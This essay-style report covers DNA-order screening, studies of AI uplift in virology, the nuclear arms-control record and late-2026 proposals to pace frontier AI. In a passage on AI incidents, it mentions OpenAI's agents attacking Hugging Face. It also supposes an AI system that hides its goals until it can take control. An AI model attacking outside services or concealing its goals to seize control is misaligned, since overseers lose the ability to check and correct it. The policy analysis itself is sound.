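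Earlier detection helps in the same way. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak four weeks sooner means one-sixteenth as many people are infected when the response begins. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, and the authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December. Researchers published the virus's genome sequence 11 days later.

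Routine tests look for known diseases, but sequencing all the genetic material in a wastewater sample can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. AI can help interpret the results, but somebody still has to collect samples in many cities every week, including in years when they find nothing. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring, and calls for systems that run continuously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls American biosecurity governance structurally incapable of detecting some kinds of threat.

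Protective equipment works even against pathogens nobody has identified. A good respirator filters particles whatever they contain, so governments can buy respirators years in advance, though most hadn't by 2020. In March of that year, American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks the country would need in a full-scale pandemic, and factories took many months to catch up. Improving ventilation doesn't require a scientific discovery either, but it takes longer because builders have to refit schools, offices and hospitals one at a time.

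### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders could prevent a release, while the other defences limit the damage after one. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, which can check whether an order matches something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical material, and therefore the key place to stop misuse.

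Defenders can update the screening of DNA orders faster than a vaccine stockpile because screening depends partly on software. Most systems compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that this becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. Researchers led by a team at Microsoft found such a gap in late 2023, worked confidentially with makers of screening software to close it, and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. The updated tools still missed about 3 percent of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work.

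That is a fairly good result, because the researchers found the gap before any known attacker did and had fixes in place before they published. But repairing one weakness took a large part of two years, while design tools kept improving. An update also protects only the companies that screen.

Lawmakers have been slow to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A US advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government focus on the point of sale, but the first official guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Most were reports, letters or bills with no legal force.

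In 2024 the Biden administration made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding, with a stricter second stage due in October 2026. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days, but they took 18 months. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

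The policy requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a government agency has tested, and report suspicious requests. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. This is much stronger than the old system, in which suppliers vouched for themselves.

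The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers may screen these customers but don't have to. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close the gap, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market.

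Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August ministers were considering a screening law. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening for all sellers in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026 (Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*), and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. As of late 2026, no general law in force in the United States, Britain or the EU requires every seller to screen.

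American rules may still influence companies elsewhere, because American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, hopes that more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030, and that 90 percent will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists these among the funder's conditions for victory. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and 90 percent of those passed the test, 28 percent of all suppliers would still have no reliable check. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep would-be attackers from learning which suppliers those are.

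### What AI knows about virology

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, tests knowledge of how to solve practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 percent on average, and the best model scored 43.8 percent (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). That model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94 percent of the experts on questions from their own specialties (METR, 2026).

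The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A person can know why an experiment failed and still lack the skill to do it properly.

AI companies have taken precautions without waiting for proof that their models could help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, and Google reported in August that one of its Gemini models might have reached an early warning level. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous biological conversations and tighter security against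 theft of the model. They can be ready on the day a model is released, sooner than any other biological defence, but they don't protect against a model that anyone can download and modify.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus.

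Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

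So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large benefit, but weak evidence that they gave none.

The result also surprised the experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would finish. They overestimated both how much AI would help and how easily beginners could do the work.

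AI helped more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, although it made no clear difference on one long-form virology test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents also beat the median expert at several computer-based tasks, including laboratory automation. If machines take over more of the physical lab work, novices' lack of manual skill will matter less.

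### How far physical work slows attackers

The laboratory trial supports one argument against alarm, that attackers face physical delays too. They need equipment, materials and practical skill, and must obtain these without attracting attention. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. The trial's participants had an easier task than a real attacker in one important respect, because the researchers gave them a working laboratory and supplies.

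This is a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot could soon turn any angry person into a bioterrorist. It is less reassuring about people who already have some training. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask an AI model better questions and spot mistakes that novices often miss. The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old.

Physical delays also slow defenders more than attackers. Both face the same slow laboratory work, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, on a small scale, while defenders may then have to spend years manufacturing and distributing billions of doses and masks.

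### What a delay is worth without money

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month $T$ and attackers need another $a$ months to make use of it. Governments commit money to a defence in month $m$, and it takes $d$ months to build. The period without protection is then

$$(m + d) - (T + a)$$

months. With invented numbers, let the capability be 12 months away, attackers need 12 months and the defence take 60. The table shows how long people go unprotected:

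| When governments commit the money | No delay in AI | AI delayed by a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 36 months | 24 months |
| When the capability arrives | 48 months | 48 months |

If governments start paying for biological defences only when the danger appears, slowing AI postpones the unprotected period without shortening it. Committing the money a year earlier shortens that period by as much as delaying AI by a year would if the spending date were fixed. The defences would also help against natural pandemics.

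Recent decisions don't suggest that governments would use extra time well. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had developed so quickly. The new screening policy relies heavily on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must write the standards and test the software. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the government gave the agency these duties without enough money to carry them out, and that Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure whether the funding will arrive. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening only one tool among many and asks for more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness.

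With current budgets, an extra year before AI becomes much more capable in biology would therefore help mainly with screening. The American policy would come fully into force, and the EU might adopt its law. The extra year would help far less with vaccines, and would do almost nothing for masks that nobody has ordered or buildings that nobody plans to refit.

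## What nuclear weapons show about late governance

Slower progress helps only if governments use the extra time, and nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how governments use it. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but the first treaty limits on nuclear arsenals came almost 27 years later. People who want slower AI progress can cite this delay as a case of rules coming too late. Sceptics can reply that rival governments would not have agreed any sooner if the bomb had been developed more slowly.

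### From the first warnings to the first limits

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August that a nuclear arms race would follow the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bohr left the second meeting thinking he had persuaded Roosevelt, who suspected that Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944, the senior science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945, eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race harder to prevent.

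In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one of the same type three years later.

The table shows how long each main measure took and how many warheads existed at the end of that year. The American figures are official and come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) and NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). The Soviet figures are estimates by two independent researchers, reprinted in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

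| Measure | Date | Time since Hiroshima | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for international control (never adopted) | June 1946 | 10 months | 9 | 0 |
| US Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 | 1 year | 9 | 0 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | 12 years | 5,543 | 660 |
| Hotline and Partial Test Ban Treaty | June and August 1963 | 18 years | 28,133 | 4,238 |
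| Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | July 1968 | 23 years | 29,561 | 9,399 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | March 1970 | 25 years | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| First limits on arsenals | May 1972 | 27 years | 26,516 | 14,478 |

Between 1946 and 1960, the number of American warheads doubled about every 15 months. Their total explosive power grew even faster. From 1954 to 1956, as hydrogen bombs entered the arsenal, it rose 27-fold while the number of warheads roughly doubled.

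The limits of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile, and the build-up continued. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 68,000 warheads, two-thirds more than in 1972. All of the growth was Soviet, since the American arsenal had already peaked in 1967, when no treaty limited its size. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads.

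### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The original American plan came from a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading expert. The committee didn't think inspections alone could prevent cheating, so it proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread these plants among countries so that none would have a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to a government history published by OSTI, the committee left out penalties because it didn't want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

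President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote parts of it. His version left mining to private companies, promised swift punishment for violators, and removed the Security Council veto that the Soviet Union could have used to block that punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the United States could have learned what its rival had and then abandoned the process while still holding its own bombs.

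Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the United States wanted the Soviets to give up their only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, before it decided whether to continue negotiating. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would first give up its main advantage by destroying its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. His proposal also left each country to punish violations under its own laws and kept the veto.

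Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. His papers, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he followed the negotiations closely, but that doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

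Many American officials also saw little need for a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon. People in Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

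Goodwill alone might not have solved the problem of inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a country needs to see enough of a rival's territory to detect cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. Inspectors with enough access to find a secret Soviet bomb plant would also have learned where American bombers should strike. The Soviet Union had no bomb to deter such an attack, so an inspection system that reassured Washington would have looked very dangerous to Moscow.

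### Too sudden, or no basis for a deal

The bomb's sudden appearance could explain the long delay. Very few people outside the project knew about the bomb until August 1945. Legislators and diplomats then had to deal with a weapon they barely understood while also rebuilding after a world war.

But governments acted quickly where they didn't need a rival's agreement. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The act moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee had finished its detailed plan for international control just seven months after Hiroshima. The shock of the bomb may have helped, since Zaidi and Dafoe find that it made leaders consider proposals they would normally have dismissed as naive.

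The domestic law did not restrain the arms race, because the new commission's job included building bombs. The law also made international control harder to achieve, because scientists who supported both causes spent much of their time lobbying Congress over the domestic law, and the dispute divided them.

Surprise is therefore a poor explanation for most of the 27 years. It may account for some of the confusion in 1945 and 1946, but the two sides then had three more years before the first Soviet test and still didn't agree. They missed another chance in 1952, when the US government tested the first hydrogen bomb. Bush had urged it to postpone the test and seek an agreement not to test such weapons. The agreement would have needed little inspection because each side could have detected the other's large explosions from a distance.

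These failures support the other explanation, that the rivals would not have agreed however long they had. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. But the same two rivals signed agreements during the Cold War, from 1963 onwards. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, concludes from a wider range of cases that arms control is possible in both tense and calm periods.

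At least two conditions had changed by 1972. One was that countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, without admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that this explains why talks on freezing arsenals failed in 1964 while similar talks succeeded in 1972.

The Soviet Union was also catching up, from 18 percent as many warheads as the United States in 1964 to 55 percent in 1972. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Before that, a freeze would have preserved the American lead, and the Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan for the same reason. Satellites and Soviet strength improved over the same years, so we can't tell from the dates alone which mattered more.

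Agreement also became easier once each side could gain something from it. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), President Nixon's officials used the 1972 treaty on missile defences to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union.

A slower build-up would probably not have led to these agreements sooner, but it could have left far fewer weapons to control. If the American arsenal had doubled every 30 months from 1946, instead of every 15, it would have held a little over 400 warheads in 1960 instead of 18,638. The first spy satellites would still have arrived that year, since they didn't depend on the number of bombs. A slower race might have delayed the point at which each side could destroy the other, but a few hundred warheads each would have been enough to do so.

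### What followed the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to war. Important messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

The crisis evidently made both leaders more willing to compromise, but negotiators had already done much of the work on the test ban in talks that began in 1958. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect them from afar. It allowed underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

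Fear of nuclear war led to less when the two sides had no way to check each other's compliance. The attempt to freeze arsenals failed in 1964, soon after the Cuban missile crisis. The Berlin crisis of 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border, did not lead to any limits on nuclear weapons either. A near-disaster seems most likely to produce an agreement when negotiators already have a draft and both sides can check compliance with it.

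Rivals may also turn to arms control for reasons other than fear. Vaynman argues in a later book that changes of leader and social unrest can make them willing to try it, because neither side can rely on its old expectations. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. But Stalin died in 1953, and the first limits on arsenals did not come until 19 years later.

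AI incidents could likewise make governments more willing to act, but waiting for one is risky. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but it did little damage and led to no international limits. A worse incident might do more to persuade governments, or it might be the catastrophe they needed to prevent. An AI system that hid its goals until it could take control might give no warning.

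Even a fast response might fall further behind AI than it did behind nuclear weapons. The American arsenal grew by about 10 percent in the year that included the Cuban crisis. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it quadruples in the eight months it took to agree on the hotline.

### How far the comparison fits AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the differences between the two technologies can help show which nuclear policies would probably fail for AI, though many critics consider the technologies too different to compare.

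Nuclear weapons and AI are most alike in how they are developed. In both cases, a few organisations make rapid progress, partly in secret, while competing with rivals who may be close behind. Ord (2022) studied the wartime bomb project for lessons about similar technologies. According to Hatz's summary, Ord concludes that important ideas would leak even under security as tight as the bomb project's, so developers who left safety work until just before they built powerful AI would have little time for it. That is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause near the end, unless rivals pause too.

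The differences between nuclear weapons and AI mostly suggest that AI will be harder to control. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that nuclear technology needs specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world, and treats this as part of what makes it a well-defined target for regulation. In the first decades after 1945, governments also controlled nearly all work on nuclear technology. Private companies develop most AI, and its software is easy to copy. However, training the strongest models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which may be as useful to inspectors as uranium is.

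Civilian uses make agreements harder too. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were difficult to hide. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma, in which states want to restrict a weapon without losing the civilian benefits of the same technology. AI software is more like aircraft, since civilian versions can be put to military use, but the largest data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, much as battleships were.

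Nuclear weapons also reach a point at which more of them add little. Once a country can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker, another thousand warheads barely improve its position, so it can accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state. If there is none, the leading country may never feel it has enough. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, who suggest that countries could create a limit themselves by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligence. That might deter a race, but it could also start a war if a government mistook an ordinary project for such an attempt.

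Before the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, some people proposed using force against it, including several American generals and, for a time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who feared a far worse war later. Zaidi and Dafoe think American overconfidence may have helped prevent such an attack, because officials who expected to keep their monopoly for years had less reason to strike. It also made them less interested in a deal. Better information about a rival's AI could make an agreement more urgent but also make a first strike more tempting.

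Unlike nuclear weapons, AI already does some of the research that produces its successors, so a government that falls behind in regulating it may face a technology that advances faster each year. Hiroshima also showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do, while many dangers from AI remain disputed. Negotiators took almost 27 years to limit nuclear weapons, even though they were in several ways easier to control than AI, which is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty will come quickly once the danger is obvious. The Atomic Energy Act is a better precedent for domestic law, because a government can regulate its own AI companies without waiting for a rival.

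### What survival proves

Nuclear war hasn't destroyed civilisation in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. This could mean that late governance was good enough, or that people were lucky.

Survival alone is weak evidence that the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war was low. If the annual risk had been 0.1 percent, the chance of getting through 77 years would have been 93 percent. If it had been 1 percent, the chance would still have been 46 percent, so survival favours the lower figure by only about two to one. People can also look back only on a history that they or their ancestors survived, which makes the past look safer than it was. This bias is smaller for nuclear war than for human extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to study it.

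Individual crises suggest that luck played a part in avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Three crises, each with a one-in-three chance of war, would leave only a 30 percent chance of avoiding war in all of them. During the Cuban crisis, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, reportedly helped dissuade its captain from firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system signaled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Historians disagree about how close either incident came to war, but neither man was following a procedure that could be relied on every time.

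The agreements were useful, even if they were late. By 2020 the American arsenal had fallen to 3,750 warheads, 88 percent below its peak. Most of that reduction came after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, so much of it was due to better relations. The progress may not last. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists several treaties that countries have abandoned, and Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023.

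Late rules could help with nuclear weapons because much of the danger is a state hazard, which builds up each year that the arsenals exist. Suppose the annual hazard was 1 percent for the first 27 years and rules then cut it to 0.2 percent for the next 54. The chance of surviving all 81 years would be 68 percent, compared with 44 percent without rules and 85 percent with rules from the start. Rules that came 27 years late would still provide more than half the benefit of having them from the start.

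The dangers of misuse and war from AI may follow this pattern, since they can continue as long as dangerous systems are available. But loss of control may not follow it. If a single advance to a much stronger system could end human control in year 10, a rule introduced in year 27 would be too late to prevent it.

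## Whether a deliberate slowdown would work

A limit on AI could fail even if it comes in time. Companies might keep racing while complying with it, or a country that slows down might lose its lead to a less careful rival. The main proposals date from the second half of 2026, and they restrict very different things.

### What the proposals would restrict

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He added that the steps needn't happen strictly in this order.

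In November Amodei outlined an American law based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, an internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
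- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic grants voluntarily becomes compulsory for every frontier company.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company can't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency can lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law blocks models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

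The speed limit is meant to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

OpenAI wants common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. Pretraining loss would be one of several measures of whether a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI hasn't said where the thresholds should be or how a company would pass the check. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company also asked Congress for compulsory testing, independent assessment and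 evaluation before deployment.

The AI Futures Project defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed, in one country or worldwide. Its options include a pause in capability research and a monthly cap on risk that slows a company whenever its models become too dangerous. Other options would require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for safety and customers, or to do their research with older models. Lifland, writing for the group, now prefers a direct cap on the computing power companies use for AI research over Amodei's capability thresholds.

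Amodei's waiting period is a mild version of the rule about older models. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, so an agency would probably have to lengthen the wait considerably.

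### Who has committed to what

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure these controls work. An independent auditor and an independent committee of the company's board provide further oversight. The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

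Anthropic went further on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

| Measure | Who has accepted it | Terms |
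|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, OpenAI | Voluntary |
| Safety controls and audits | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Voluntary, no penalties |
| Wait before a new model helps build later ones | Anthropic | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks |
| Common limits on capability | None of these companies | OpenAI's proposal has no thresholds yet |
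| Cap on research computing power | None of these companies | |

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low.

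In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer absurdly small. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. Amodei had already said that six weeks is substantial in this industry. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

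### Why one company's restraint achieves little

Gan's second paper extends the one-company model to three companies that compete for commercial leadership. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but a company that finishes takeoff earlier is more likely to win the market. With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

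Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard. If a common rule sets the same pace for everyone, the month is worthwhile to the industry when $V$ is at least $r$, the monthly cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. A company that chooses for itself accepts the month only if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $\kappa$ measures how much an early finish improves a company's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. With $N = 3$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent, 33 times the industry's threshold. The term $Nr$ is larger than $r$ because each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. The rest of the right-hand side comes from each company's fear of losing the market.

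| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last figure falls to 4.1 percent if companies must also spend a quarter of their computing power on safety.

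When one company slows down alone, it reduces only its own share of the hazard. If its third of the hazard disappeared completely and its rivals changed nothing, the cumulative hazard would fall from 1.39 to 0.92 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 60 percent. The rivals also slow down a little, because each is more likely to win and gains less from another month's lead. That lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent, so slowing down alone achieves about 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule does.

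A voluntary promise by all three companies to go slowly wouldn't last in this model, since each could gain by breaking it. The Accord wouldn't slow the race either. If its audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54 percent.

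If companies published every capability finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no reason to race. Plan A's publication rules rely partly on this effect. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research secret, and foreign rivals would also read what they did publish.

Gan's results don't prove that competition drives today's companies. Gan chose $\kappa$ to make the companies spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race. The common rule with no deadline is close to a complete halt, and Gan's calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the gain is much smaller.

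The model also leaves out persuasion. Häggström supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), the position that a leading company should stop and tell the public why. That might move governments to impose the common rule. Amodei expects Anthropic to have some influence on rivals without stopping, because they copy safety practices that help it recruit. This may spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is unlikely to spread a long delay that would make a company lose its lead.

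### A rival that doesn't slow down

An American law could bind every American company and still leave Chinese companies free to continue. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the AI Futures Project uses 4 to 8 months. A 69-month takeoff is far longer than either estimate. In Gan's model of international competition in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an American industry that followed the common rule alone would lose its lead after about 14 months. Gan assumes that the new leader gains safety knowledge only half as fast, so it would also be less careful.

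A lead does last longer than its length suggests if the follower depends on copying. Its engineers can read published research, steal secrets, or use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. If copying contributes $u$ times as much to the follower's progress as its own research does, the time it needs to catch up with a halted leader is

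$$\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

times the original lead. With $u = 4$ this is about 2, so a six-month lead allows a pause of about 12 months. But Gan didn't measure how much Chinese companies copy. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take a year.

Restrictions on chips and copying could extend this time. In Gan's simulations, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate of copying raises it to 14.9 months. Better security against theft and distillation may therefore gain more time than chip controls, though neither gains close to a decade. Amodei supports both export controls on China and negotiation with it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) names three chip-control bills that he wants Congress to pass.

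Timing matters as much as the length of the delay. The table shows Gan's results for the whole world when the follower keeps racing, except in the last row:

| Policy in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe worldwide |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% |
| Older models for research | 87% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% |
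| The same pause in both countries | 27% |

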